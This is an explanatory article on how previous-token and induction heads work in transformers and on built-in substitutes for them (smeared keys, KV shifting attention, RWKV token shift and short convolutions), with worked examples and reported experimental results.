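# Built-in substitutes for previous-token heads: smeared keys, token shift and short convolutions

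## What does a previous-token head do, and why might an architecture build it in?

A previous-token head is a component of a transformer language model that copies information from each token, a word or piece of a word, to the token right after it. Many transformers learn these heads during training, and another learned component, the induction head, usually depends on them. Induction heads let a model continue a passage by repeating what followed the same token earlier. Because copying from one position to the next is so simple, some architectures build it in by mixing each token's vectors with those of the token before it. Smeared keys, token shift and short convolutions all do this. How well they replace the learned heads matters for the design of language models and is evidence about what previous-token heads do in the models that learn them.

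### Attention and the residual stream

At each position in a text, a language model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each layer then adds its output to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. A typical layer has an attention part, which is the only part that moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately.

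An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. From the vector x_i at position i, a head computes a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_i = W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i, where the W's are learned matrices. The attention score between position i and an earlier position j is the dot product q_i · k_j, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix W_O and adds the result to the residual stream at position i. A causal mask excludes later positions, so the vector at position i can hold information only from position i and earlier positions.

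At position i, a previous-token head attends mostly to position i − 1. In the two-layer, attention-only model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, one first-layer head did this, with smaller weights on the current token and the token two back. A head's queries and keys determine where it takes information from, while W_V and W_O determine what it takes and in what form it arrives. Elhage and colleagues treat these as two separable circuits, and induction depends on the separation.

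### The two-head circuit

Suppose token A is at position 5, token B is at position 6, and A appears again at position 20. If the text repeats itself, B comes next.

The previous-token head at position 6 first attends to position 5 and adds a transformed copy of A to the residual stream, so position 6 now holds the token B and a mark meaning "preceded by A". In a later layer, the induction head computes its query from the A at position 20. Its key matrix extracts the mark at position 6 and mostly filters out B, so the key matches the query and the head attends to position 6. Its value matrix extracts B itself, which the head copies to position 20, raising B's probability as the next token.

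For this to work, the vector for "preceded by A" has to differ from the vector for "is A"; otherwise the query would match position 5 just as well as position 6. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) shows that even a random matrix can keep the two apart. If w_E(a) is the vector for token a, the previous-token head writes w_1(a) = W_O W_V w_E(a). In a high-dimensional space, multiplying a vector by a random matrix gives a result almost at right angles to the original. The head's output therefore has its own direction in the residual stream, and a later head can respond to it alone.

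Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, meaning that the output of an earlier head feeds into the keys of a later one. In Q-composition and V-composition, it feeds into the queries and values instead. K-composition was the main form of composition in their small models, and they describe induction as computing each key from tokens shifted one place back. They tested this account on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are useless, and the induction heads still attended to the right places.

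Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues later found the same mechanism in a model's weights. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), they trained a two-layer model to give the label of an item after a list of item-label pairs, then re-expressed its matrices in terms of tokens and positions. In the first layer, every position attended to the one before it. The second layer matched the query against what the first had retrieved. They proved that training could move the weights of a simplified version of the model in only 19 directions. In practice, the weights moved far in only three of them, one for the one-step copy, one for the match and one for the output. When they let the weights change in only those three directions, the induction head formed in much the same way and slightly sooner.

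Some models perform induction without a previous-token head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism in GPT-2, which adds a vector for each position to the residual stream. If token A appears at positions 5 and 20, an earlier head attends from position 20 to position 5 and copies the earlier position. The induction head turns that into a query for position 6. The shift by one happens in the query, so no token needs information from its predecessor. A model that uses this mechanism has less to gain from keys that already include the preceding token.

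### Why one attention layer falls short

With only one attention layer, the head at position 20 could attend to position 5 or position 6, but neither works. Position 5 is easy to find because it holds A, but the causal mask keeps B out of its vector, so copying from there yields A again. Position 6 holds B, but in a single layer its score, q_20 · k_6, depends only on the tokens A and B and perhaps on their positions, so it is the same whether B followed A or some other token. Olsson and colleagues point out that the score has to depend on the token before the attended one, which it can't do without help from an earlier head.

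One-layer models use a cruder method, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. A head attends from the current token to an earlier token that often follows it in the training data, and copies that earlier token. By their measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mainly copying. A head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at" must also wrongly make "bay" more likely after "keep … in", because it cannot treat the three words jointly.

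Bietti and colleagues compared one-layer and two-layer transformers on artificial text built from the letter statistics of Shakespeare. Each sequence had a few trigger characters, and each trigger was always followed by the same character, chosen anew for that sequence, so the model could learn the pairings only from the sequence itself. The two-layer transformer predicted these following characters with over 99 per cent accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95 per cent when they varied. The one-layer transformer reached about 55 per cent.

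A single layer can still perform induction, but less efficiently than two. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, points out that it can gather most of the context into one position and leave the MLP there to pick out what is needed. This takes larger vectors. On a task of copying 500 tokens, a one-layer transformer needed vectors of at least 128 numbers, whereas a two-layer one succeeded with 16.

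### How researchers measure induction

Olsson and colleagues followed induction through the training of 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and the measures they used have become common. Their prefix-matching score is computed for a single head on repeated sequences of random tokens. It measures how much attention the head gives, from each token, to the tokens that came right after earlier copies of it. Random text matters because on ordinary text a head could attend to the right token merely because it is a plausible continuation. Three heads they singled out in the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.75, 0.85 and 0.94. The head that scored 0.85 also helped to translate between English, French and German, which suggests that such heads can match tokens by meaning as well as by identity.

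The in-context learning score measures how much a longer text helps the whole model's predictions. This is broader than the ability to pick up a task from a few worked examples. The loss at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, in nats. The score is the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts. (Olsson and colleagues write the subtraction both ways round; in this order, a higher score means that the model gets more out of the extra context.) The score is a poor measure of a model's overall quality. After early training, it was about 0.4 nats for both tiny models and the largest ones, because the large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens.

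The score rises abruptly to that 0.4 nats, which is equivalent to giving the correct token about one and a half times the probability. It is under 0.15 before roughly 2.5 billion training tokens and reaches its final level by about 5 billion. Induction heads appear in the same window, and the training loss, which otherwise falls more and more slowly, shows a visible bump. Olsson and colleagues call this the phase change, and one-layer models do not go through it.

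The timing is weak evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning, and it is less precise for the large models, which have 14 or 15 saved snapshots each, compared with 200 for the small ones. There is better evidence from small attention-only models, where removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Nobody ran that test on the large models in the study, so the evidence for them is mainly correlational.

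### Associative recall as a test

Natural text mixes induction with everything else a model has learned, so researchers who compare architectures often use a synthetic task, associative recall. The model sees a list of key-value pairs and must give the value for a key that it meets again. Here "key" means a token in the list, not the attention vector of the same name. In the version called multi-query associative recall, or MQAR, one sequence contains many such queries. With four pairs it might run

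A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 → C ? A ? F ? B ?

and the correct answers are 6, 4, 1 and 3. In general, whenever a token has occurred before, the model should output the token that came right after it. This is induction under another name, and it meets the same obstacle: to find the 6, attention needs some sign at its position that C came just before.

*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) introduced MQAR because the older test was misleading. That test had one query, at a fixed place, and a vocabulary of under 50 tokens. Models without attention solved it perfectly but lagged behind transformers on real text. The paper traced 82 per cent of the average gap to tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the text but rarely in training, although such tokens make up only 6.4 per cent of the data. On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters beat Hyena, an attention-free model, with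 1.4 billion. MQAR reproduced the gap at a small scale. Two-layer attention models solved it with 64-dimensional vectors at every length tried, up to 512 tokens, while the attention-free models needed wider vectors as the sequences grew.

Researchers still use associative recall as a task. The shortest training sequences in *Memory by Design* (2026) hold four key-value pairs in 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) samples keys and values independently so that a model cannot memorise the pairings during training. Allen-Zhu leaves associative recall out of a set of benchmark tasks, arguing that small, shallow models solve it too easily for it to reveal much about an architecture. That is a fair objection to using it for general comparisons, but its narrowness is useful for studying the one-step copy because the task requires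 little else.

### A fixed step instead of a search

Attention suits the induction head because the matching token may be anywhere and can be found only by its content. The previous-token head doesn't need this search, because its source is always one position back.

In a replication published alongside the paper of Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replaced the attention scores of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions and compared the result with removing the heads. Exact attention to the previous token undid 99 per cent of the increase in loss caused by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple matching rule undid about 65 per cent, and adding a rule for longer matches undid another 10 percentage points. So in these models a fixed pattern could replace the previous-token head's attention pattern with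 almost no increase in loss.

Attention is a roundabout way to learn that constant. Over a context of 8,192 tokens, a head computes about 33.6 million scores, of which only 8,191 link a token to its immediate predecessor. The small models of Olsson and colleagues have vectors of 768 numbers and 12 heads per layer; at the usual head size of 64, each head has close to 200,000 weights. Mixing each token's vector with the previous one, using a separate weight for each number in both vectors, takes 1,536 weights. Allen-Zhu compares using global attention for such a small transfer to "shooting a bird with a cannon", and names a family of short convolutions Canon layers after both the cannon and the musical canon, in which voices repeat a melody at a delay.

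The built-in alternatives share one general form. If h_t is some vector that the model computes at position t, local mixing replaces it with

h'_t = w_0 ⊙ h_t + w_1 ⊙ h_{t−1} + w_2 ⊙ h_{t−2} + …

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number and each w holds one weight for every channel, that is, for every entry of the vector. Positions before the start of the text usually count as zero. The kernel size is the number of positions in the sum, counting the current one, so a kernel of size 1 mixes nothing. As soon as w_1 is not zero, the vector at B's position contains a trace of A, and no attention head has had to put it there.

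This formula adds information about A to B more crudely than a previous-token head does. A head passes A through its own matrices and can write the result in new directions, whereas the formula only rescales A channel by channel and adds it to B. Later matrices then have to separate the two. Only experiments on trained models can show whether this matters in practice.

Designs differ in which vectors they mix, how far back they reach and whether the weights depend on the input. Smeared keys, which Olsson and colleagues devised to test their account of induction, change only the attention keys and reach back one position. Token shift, from the recurrent RWKV models, mixes a layer's input at each position with its input at the previous position. Short convolutions usually span four positions and can act on queries, keys and values, or outside attention. Allen-Zhu keeps the weights of Canon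 layers the same for every input because it was unclear whether input-dependent weights would help enough to be worthwhile. Short convolutions are now used beyond small experiments. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, lists two very large open models that include them, Inkling with 975 billion parameters and Marin with 535 billion.

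## How do smeared and shifted keys work, and what happened when models were trained with them?

Smeared keys began as an experiment on induction heads. Olsson and colleagues wanted better evidence than timing that these heads cause in-context learning, so they changed the transformer to make induction heads easier to form and checked whether in-context learning changed too. Two years later, researchers at the Chinese company Baichuan applied a similar change to both keys and values, and pretrained models of up to 19 billion parameters with it.

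### One extra number per head

An induction head's keys need information about the preceding token, which normally comes from an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues built it into the keys themselves. They gave each head one trainable number, a, and replaced the key at position j with

k'_j = s k_j + (1 − s) k_{j−1}, where s = 1 / (1 + e^{−a})

The sigmoid function turns a into s and keeps s between 0 and 1, so the new key is a weighted average of two ordinary keys. At s = 1 the head is an ordinary attention head, and at s close to 0 each position has almost exactly the ordinary key of the token before it. The first token keeps its own key because no token comes before it. A layer with 12 heads gains only 12 parameters.

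The queries and values stay as they were. A key affects only how much attention a position receives, and for induction this should depend mostly on the token before that position, A. The head then has to copy the token at the position, B, and if the value also contained A, the head would copy some of A too. The query needs only the current token, which it already has.

### A worked example

In the sequence X A B C A, the final A should attend to B, because B followed the earlier A. Suppose that each token's query and key are the same unit vector, at right angles to the vectors of all other tokens, and that the attention score is 10 times the dot product.

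With smeared keys, the earlier A has the key sA + (1 − s)X, so it scores 10s against the query. B has the key sB + (1 − s)A and scores 10(1 − s). The final A can also attend to itself, with a score of 10s, while X and C score zero. The softmax turns these scores into the following shares of attention, in per cent:

| s | Earlier A | B | Final A | X and C together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary keys) | 50.0 | less than 0.01 | 50.0 | less than 0.01 |
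| 0.5 | 33.2 | 33.2 | 33.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 10.6 | 78.4 | 10.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 99.91 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

An even mixture is not enough, because at s = 0.5 the head attends equally to two copies of A and one B, and so copies A twice as strongly as B. In general, B gets e^{10(1−2s)} times as much attention as either A. A head can increase the factor of 10 by learning larger query and key matrices. With a factor of 50, s = 0.4 would give B 99.99 per cent of the attention. But at s = 0.5 or above, no factor gives B more attention than either A. An induction head of this simple kind should therefore learn an s below 0.5, preferably well below. For s = 0.1, a has to be about −2.2.

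Longer texts also require a larger factor. If the same five tokens were in an 8,192-token context and all the others scored zero, B's share at s = 0.1 would fall from 99.9 per cent to about 50 per cent. Doubling the factor to 20 would raise it to 99.99 per cent.

Since every head has its own a, some heads in a layer can learn a small s while others keep s close to 1 and still find tokens by the tokens' own identity. Olsson and colleagues describe the rule and the models but don't give the values of s that the heads learned. Later work from Baichuan gives some learned weights, but for a slightly different rule.

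A smeared key includes information from only one earlier position, which limits the patterns it can match. Suppose a text contains A B C, later D B E, and then A B again. C is the better prediction, but a head that matches only the current B can't distinguish the two earlier cases. Many learned induction heads match several preceding tokens, which requires information from earlier positions in the query as well as the key. A one-layer model with smeared keys doesn't put that information in the query.

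### The experiment on one and two layers

Olsson and colleagues made their predictions in advance. If induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, smeared keys should produce the phase change in one-layer models and might make it happen earlier in deeper ones. If induction heads are one of several major mechanisms, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time.

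The experiment compared smeared-key models with one and two layers to ordinary models of the same sizes. All had the same width and number of heads as the other small models in the study, and all trained for 10,000 steps on about 10 billion tokens of web text, books and code. They received the same examples in the same order, so differences in the data can't explain the results. None of the models added position vectors to the residual stream. This ruled out the pointer-arithmetic form of induction that GPT-2 appears to use, so the ordinary models needed to move information from one token to the next for induction.

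With smeared keys, the one-layer model went through the phase change, which the ordinary one-layer model never did. The two-layer model went through it earlier than its control. In ordinary small models, the change comes at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues show the earlier onset in training curves but do not state how much earlier it is. They describe it as holding for "two-layer and larger models", but the smeared-key models they present have only one or two layers.

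The one-layer result is the more informative of the two. A one-layer model has no second attention layer to combine with the first, yet it still went through the phase change, so combining attention layers can't be essential to the phase change as long as the keys contain the preceding token. This counts against a rival explanation, that the phase change is the point at which a model learns to combine its layers, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms.

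However, the experiment doesn't completely isolate induction, because smeared keys help any head that needs to know what came before the token it attends to, not only induction heads. Each model was also trained only once. Olsson and colleagues grade this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones. They conclude that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large increase in in-context learning, but accept that larger models may also use other mechanisms or change mechanism later in training.

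### Shifting the values too

The Baichuan researchers wanted better language models, and took the theory of induction heads as their starting point. In KV shifting attention, which Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, introduced, a head mixes both its keys and its values with those of the previous token:

k'_j = α1 k_j + α2 k_{j−1}

v'_j = β1 v_j + β2 v_{j−1}

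The four weights are trainable. α1 and β1 start as random numbers between 0 and 1, and α2 and β2 start at 1 − α1 and 1 − β1. Training doesn't enforce these limits, so the weights can become negative or grow, whereas the sigmoid in smeared keys always produces an average. At the first position, the missing predecessor counts as zero.

An induction head corresponds to α1 = 0, α2 = 1, β1 = 1 and β2 = 0. The key at B's position is then the key of A, and the value is still that of B. Moving keys forward in this way respects the causal mask. Leaving the keys in place and giving A's position the value of the next token would produce the same pairing but break the mask, because the newest token would need the value of a token that does not exist yet.

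The opposite setting, with an unshifted key and a shifted value, retrieves the token before a match. Xu, Wang and Chen (2025), in *KV shifting attention enhances language modeling*, suggest that a model could use this to check its predictions. One head with shifted keys could guess the next token. A later head could look up that guess in the context, retrieve the token before it, and compare that token with the current one. If they differ, an MLP could discard the guess. This is an interpretation of what the design makes possible, and a trained model may not work this way.

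The change needs few extra parameters and little extra memory. In models where several heads share the same keys and values, each shared set needs four weights. The 2.9-billion-parameter model has 128 such sets, so this adds 512 parameters. While generating text, the model also has to store each set's latest unmixed key and value for the next token. The published code shifts the keys before applying the rotary position encoding, so the previous token's key gets the current token's position.

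### Less depth, and perhaps less width

Xu and colleagues argue that induction with ordinary attention needs extra width as well as an extra layer. In the ordinary circuit, B's position has to hold both B and a copy of A until a later layer reads them, even if A doesn't help predict what follows B. Shifted keys don't put this copy in the residual stream.

To make the comparison precise, they define an ideal induction head. Its output is a weighted average of the earlier token vectors x_i, and the weight of position i is proportional to

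exp(x_L · x_{i−1} / τ − m (L − i))

where L is the current position and τ is a small constant that sharpens the match. The last term slightly favors recent positions, as in ALiBi, a position encoding that subtracts a penalty proportional to distance.

For token vectors of d numbers, an existing construction approximates this head with two ordinary layers and a width of 2d. Half of each vector holds the token and the other half holds a copy of its predecessor. The copy is slightly inexact because the first-layer head relies on ALiBi's distance penalty and also gives a little attention to tokens further back. The error is of order e^{−p}, where p is the strength of the penalty. A single layer with shifted keys and a width of d computes the ideal head without this error, which can be proved by setting α1 = 0, α2 = 1 and every matrix to the identity.

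The saving in depth is well supported, since one ordinary attention layer can't perform induction efficiently. The saving in width is less certain, because both results show only that a given width is enough, not that a two-layer transformer needs 2d. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this. Ordinary models can also store two tokens in the same vector with some noise, as Bietti and colleagues showed with random matrices.

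A third theorem concerns training. Xu and colleagues fixed all the matrices at the identity, so that only the four mixing weights could change, and considered a sequence in which just the last token, A, had appeared before. The attention scores are then α1 for both copies of A, α2 for B, and zero for everything else, as in the worked example but without the factor of 10. With very wide vectors, the model's output scores for the two main candidates become

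- for B, the correct answer: (β1 e^{α2} + β2) / S
- for A, the main mistake: (2β1 e^{α1} + β2 e^{α2}) / S

where S is the sum of the exponentials of all the attention scores. A larger α2 moves attention to B. A larger β2 spoils the result, because it turns attention to B into a vote for A. Training pushes the weights towards α1 = 0 and β1 = 1, more slowly when the sequence contains more unrelated tokens.

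Random starting weights give some heads an advantage by placing them close to the induction setting. With uniformly random starting values, about one head in 25 begins with α1 below 0.2 and β1 above 0.8. In a real model, such a head still has to learn query and key matrices that match a token with itself, which the theorem assumes are already in place.

### Tests on small models

Xu and colleagues tested the claim about depth on random sequences drawn from about 8,000 tokens, in which a repeated token was always followed by the same token as before. The task resembles MQAR, except that each token is both the key for the next token and the value for the previous one. The models followed the Llama design, with MLPs and vectors of 1,024 numbers. An ordinary one-layer model struggled to learn the task. An ordinary two-layer model and a one-layer model with KV shifting both learned it perfectly,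 but the KV-shifting model learned much faster and had half the parameters. An ordinary four-layer model learned no sooner than the two-layer one.

To test the effect of width, Xu and colleagues reduced the vectors to eight numbers. The ordinary two-layer model learned very poorly, although it again had twice as many parameters as the one-layer KV-shifting model. Language models have vectors hundreds of times wider, but they argue that the result could still be relevant because a real model may perform many kinds of induction at once, all sharing the same vectors. That is plausible, but the toy task doesn't test it because it contains only one kind of induction.

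In one test, models of three sizes memorized which token followed each of about 200 fixed pairs of tokens, a task that requires no search of the context. KV shifting neither helped nor hurt at any size. This makes it less likely that shifting improves learning in general, although the task was easy.

KV shifting helped more on a task that chains several induction steps together, where each answer becomes the starting point for the next search. Ordinary five-layer models got worse beyond eight steps, while five-layer models with KV shifting still made few errors at 16. KV shifting also helped with synthetic school mathematics. After training on problems with up to 12 operations, models with KV shifting solved 89.1 per cent of problems with 15, compared with 81.5 per cent for ordinary models. When models trained on up to 21 operations and were tested on 24, the difference narrowed to 90.6 against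 87.1 per cent.

The mathematics result is preliminary. Xu and colleagues did not tune the learning rate for each design, although it strongly affected the results. At ten times the rate, the first comparison became roughly 70 against 50 per cent. They also counted a solution as correct if any step reached the right answer, even when the model continued afterwards.

### Pretraining up to 19 billion parameters

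The pretraining experiments used models of 1.5, 2.9, 6.7, 13 and 19 billion parameters. Three of these sizes trained on only 10 billion tokens, and for them Xu and colleagues compared losses. The 2.9-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens and the 19-billion-parameter models on 200 billion, enough for a comparison on standard tests. These cover predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), common sense (Winogrande and HellaSwag), school science (ARC), exam questions in English and Chinese (MMLU and CMMLU) and competition mathematics (MATH). The final scores, in per cent, were:

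| Test | 2.9B, ordinary | 2.9B, KV shifting | 19B, ordinary | 19B, KV shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 51.66 | 54.51 | 60.88 | 62.35 |
| Winogrande | 54.06 | 55.33 | 49.01 | 48.38 |
| HellaSwag | 44.49 | 44.52 | 47.36 | 48.42 |
| ARC-Easy | 36.20 | 39.02 | 33.25 | 33.28 |
| ARC-Challenge | 27.90 | 30.89 | 25.78 | 29.32 |
| CMMLU | 38.22 | 40.78 | 42.92 | 42.40 |
| MMLU | 37.26 | 40.88 | 42.68 | 43.29 |
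| MATH | 1.80 | 2.60 | 2.60 | 3.20 |
| Average | 36.45 | 38.57 | 38.06 | 38.83 |

At 2.9 billion parameters, KV shifting did better on every test, and its average score after 340 billion tokens matched the ordinary model's after 500 billion. At 19 billion parameters, its advantage was only 0.8 points. More than half of that came from ARC-Challenge, where the ordinary model scored barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing on four-option questions. The ordinary model did better on two of the eight tests. The models of the two sizes also differed in training length and learning rate, so these figures can't show whether the benefit shrinks as models grow.

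The test format also contributed to the gains. On MMLU, the smaller model gained 3.6 points when given five worked examples and 4.0 points when given none. When Xu and colleagues measured knowledge directly, without the multiple-choice format, the gain fell to 1.8 points. They suggest that KV shifting may make it easier to compare the options in a question. If so, much of the improvement on MMLU reflects better use of the context, which is what the design is for, and only part reflects greater knowledge.

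The losses are more consistent than the test scores. KV shifting had the lower loss at all five model sizes. At 1.5 billion parameters, Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with five random seeds, and KV shifting had the lower loss each time. When they continued training at that size to 30 billion tokens, the difference in loss on separate web text did not shrink. Most of the other experiments, including the long ones that produced the table's results, were single runs on private data.

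Better induction may not be the only reason for the lower loss. At a learning rate of 0.01, training failed for the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model with all five seeds, but not for the model with KV shifting. Averaging neighboring keys and values may make early training smoother, regardless of what the heads later compute. The 2.9-billion-parameter models used four times the learning rate of the other sizes, and Xu and colleagues think this partly explains why the difference in loss between the models with and without KV shifting was larger at that size. None of the pretraining comparisons separates the effect of smoother training from that of easier induction.

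### The weights that the heads learned

After pretraining the 2.9-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues checked whether the current or the previous token had the larger weight for each of the model's 128 sets of keys and values.

| | Current token's key has more weight | Previous token's key has more weight |
|---|---|---|
| Current token's value has more weight | 50 | 17 |
| Previous token's value has more weight | 9 | 52 |

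Only 17 sets have the arrangement that induction needs, with the key mainly from the previous token and the value mainly from the current one. Random starting weights would put about 32 sets in each cell, so training reduced the number of induction-like sets by almost half. After training, the key and value in most sets come mainly from the same token, so the typical head uses the shift for something else or barely needs it. This is still consistent with the theory, since a model may need only a few induction heads.

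In the 52 sets that favor the previous token for both key and value, a head still pairs each token's key with that token's value, but stores both one position late. Such a head can do most of what an ordinary head does, so training does little to change a set that starts this way by chance. That would explain why the number is so close to the 50 sets that favor the current token for both.

Xu and colleagues give exact weights for one set in the 17th layer: 0.08 for the current key, 0.43 for the previous key, 0.34 for the current value and −0.15 for the previous value. Scaled to add up to 1, the key weights correspond to s = 0.16 in a smeared key. That would give B 99.7 per cent of the attention in the worked example, so at least one set learned the kind of mixture needed for induction. Its negative value weight also subtracts A while the head copies B, which smeared keys can't do. The weights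 alone do not show that the heads using this set perform induction.

Allowing such weights seems harmless at worst. In 1.5-billion-parameter models, using a sigmoid to make each pair of weights add up to 1, as smeared keys do, brought no improvement. Neither did restricting every weight to between 0 and 1.

Xu and colleagues also trained other variants at the same size and found that shifting the keys and shifting the values both helped. Reaching back two or three positions instead of one didn't help. Short convolutions usually reach back three, but they differ from KV shifting because they have separate weights for every channel, while KV shifting has one weight per position for a whole head.

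They also shifted the queries in a 19-billion-parameter model. Its training loss was similar to that of KV shifting, but after 180 billion tokens its test scores were lower than those of both KV shifting and the ordinary model. Mixing the queries can harm induction. In the worked example, the token before the final A is C, so a query made mostly of C would match the final A's own smeared key, which also contains C. The head would then attend to the final A itself. A trained head could avoid this by leaving its query unmixed, and the result comes from a single run, so the poor scores may have another cause.

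KV shifting appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Xu and colleagues have released both 2.9-billion-parameter models, so others can examine the learned weights, but they can't repeat the pretraining exactly because the training data is private. Xu and colleagues also point to BlaGPT, an open-source project whose developer implemented KV shifting independently and got better results than with ordinary attention.

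## How does token shift work in RWKV?

Token shift mixes the vectors that keys and values are computed from, one step earlier than KV shifting, which mixes the keys and values themselves. It is part of RWKV, a family of recurrent language models that grew out of an open-source project by Bo Peng. A transformer keeps the keys and values of every earlier token, whereas a recurrent model keeps only a fixed-size state, which it updates at each token. Generating a token with a recurrent model therefore takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, but the state has to hold all the information from earlier tokens that the model might use later.

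*RWKV* (Peng, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) describes the fourth version, RWKV-4, and reports models of up to 14 billion parameters that performed about as well as transformers of similar size. RWKV-4 already used token shift, and the next three versions kept it.

### Where the shift enters

Each RWKV block has two parts. Time mixing takes the place of attention and moves information between positions through the recurrent state. Channel mixing takes the place of the MLP. Both begin with token shift. If x_t is the input of time mixing at position t, then

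r_t = W_r (μ_r ⊙ x_t + (1 − μ_r) ⊙ x_{t−1})

k_t = W_k (μ_k ⊙ x_t + (1 − μ_k) ⊙ x_{t−1})

v_t = W_v (μ_v ⊙ x_t + (1 − μ_v) ⊙ x_{t−1})

Each μ is a learned vector with one weight per channel. The first token has no predecessor, so RWKV uses a zero vector instead. The keys and values resemble those in attention. The receptance vector r_t controls how much of the retrieved information passes through.

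In RWKV-4, time mixing then takes a weighted average of the values in each channel:

wkv_t = (Σ_{i<t} e^{k_i − (t−1−i)w} ⊙ v_i + e^{u + k_t} ⊙ v_t) / (Σ_{i<t} e^{k_i − (t−1−i)w} + e^{u + k_t})

The learned vector w makes older tokens count for less in the average, and u adjusts the weight of the current token. The block multiplies the average by σ(r_t), where σ is the sigmoid function, and then by an output matrix. The model can compute the average from two running sums per channel, so it doesn't need to store the individual keys and values.

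Channel mixing also applies token shift to its input, with separate mixing weights, to compute its own receptance and key. Unlike an ordinary MLP, it therefore always receives input from both the current and previous positions. To generate text, the model has to store the latest input to time mixing and to channel mixing, which takes two vectors per block.

### How it relates to a smeared key

Let M be the diagonal matrix with the entries of μ_k on its diagonal. The key is then

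k_t = W_k M x_t + W_k (I − M) x_{t−1}

If every entry of μ_k equals the same number s, the key becomes s W_k x_t + (1 − s) W_k x_{t−1}, which is a smeared key. In that case, mixing before the projection gives the same result as mixing after it. Smeared keys can have a different s for each head, while all the heads in an RWKV layer share μ_k. RWKV heads can still differ in how they mix the two tokens, because each head applies its own part of W_k to the mixed channels.

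Separate weights for each channel solve a problem with smeared keys. In a smeared key, token A contributes the same direction whether it is the current or the previous token, and only the size of the contribution differs. This is why the head in the earlier worked example could not distinguish A from B at s = 0.5. With token shift, μ_k could be 1 in half of the channels and 0 in the other half. W_k would then read the current token from one half and the previous token from the other, and could send them in different directions. However, each token would be represented by only half of its channels, a restriction that a learned previous-token head doesn't have.

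Unlike smeared keys, token shift also changes the values, the receptance and the channel mixing. For induction, the best setting would be μ_k = 0 and μ_v = μ_r = 1, the same arrangement as in KV shifting.

RWKV-4 learns its token-shift weights during training, starting from values that depend on the layer. In the first layer, the key weights for the current token start evenly spread from 0 to 1 across the channels. In later layers they start closer to 1, and in the last layer of a 24-layer model they average 0.96. The value weights start at the key weights plus an amount that rises to 0.3 in the last layer, where they average 1.26 for the current token and −0.26 for the previous one. The last layer therefore starts out subtracting some of the previous token from its values, as one set of heads in the KV-shifting model learned to do.

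### How far stacked shifts reach

Unlike smeared keys, token shift puts information about the previous token into the residual stream, and the next shift can then move it further.

Suppose the recurrent state carried nothing forward, so that wkv_t was simply v_t. In the first block, time mixing at position t would add information from t − 1. Channel mixing would then read the updated vectors at t and t − 1, and the vector at t − 1 would already contain information from t − 2. Each block would therefore extend the reach by two positions, so a model with L blocks could pass information across 2L positions by token shift alone. That is 48 positions for a 24-block model and 80 for the 40-block model with 14 billion parameters.

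In practice, the useful range is probably much shorter. Each step back multiplies the signal by a mixing weight, and at a weight of one half, about a thousandth of the signal remains after ten steps. The matrices in between can amplify the remaining signal, but the later layers also start training with very little weight on the previous token.

In addition to token shift, the recurrent state mixes information between neighboring tokens. Peng and colleagues (2023) found that many channels in the first layer of a 169-million-parameter model lose almost all earlier information within one step. Because of how the formula counts distance, these channels still average the values at t and t − 1, with weights that depend on their keys. This pattern comes partly from how the model was initialized.

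### Changes from RWKV-5 to RWKV-7

*Eagle and Finch* (Peng, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) introduced RWKV-5 (Eagle) and RWKV-6 (Finch). RWKV-5 kept the simple shift and added a fourth mixed vector for a new output gate. The paper compares token shift to a convolution with a kernel size of 2, except that the two weights for each channel must add up to 1, so the model learns only one of them.

RWKV-6 made the weights depend on the input. It first mixes the two tokens with fixed weights:

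z_t = x_t + (x_{t−1} − x_t) ⊙ μ_x

A small network then turns the result into a share m_t of the previous token for each channel, and the model mixes the two tokens again:

m_t = λ + tanh(z_t A) B

x_t + (x_{t−1} − x_t) ⊙ m_t

The matrices A and B are small because their shared inner dimension is only 32. Receptance, key, value, gate and decay each have their own pair. Together with a separate, similar network for the decay, these matrices add about 22 million parameters to a 1.6-billion-parameter model.

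The purpose was to let the content of two tokens determine how much of each enters the state. Peng and colleagues (2024) suggest that this could help induction by filtering out misleading matches before they are stored. They tested the change in a six-layer model trained on a dataset of 1.6 billion tokens:

| Token shift | Final validation loss |
|---|---|
| Input-dependent for all vectors | 2.910 |
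| Input-dependent for the decay only | 2.923 |
| Fixed weights throughout | 2.926 |

The full version lowered the loss by 0.016, or about half a per cent, and most of the reduction came from the vectors other than the decay. The table has one result per design, so it doesn't show how much the loss varies between runs. It also has no model without token shift, so it measures only the benefit of making the shift more flexible.

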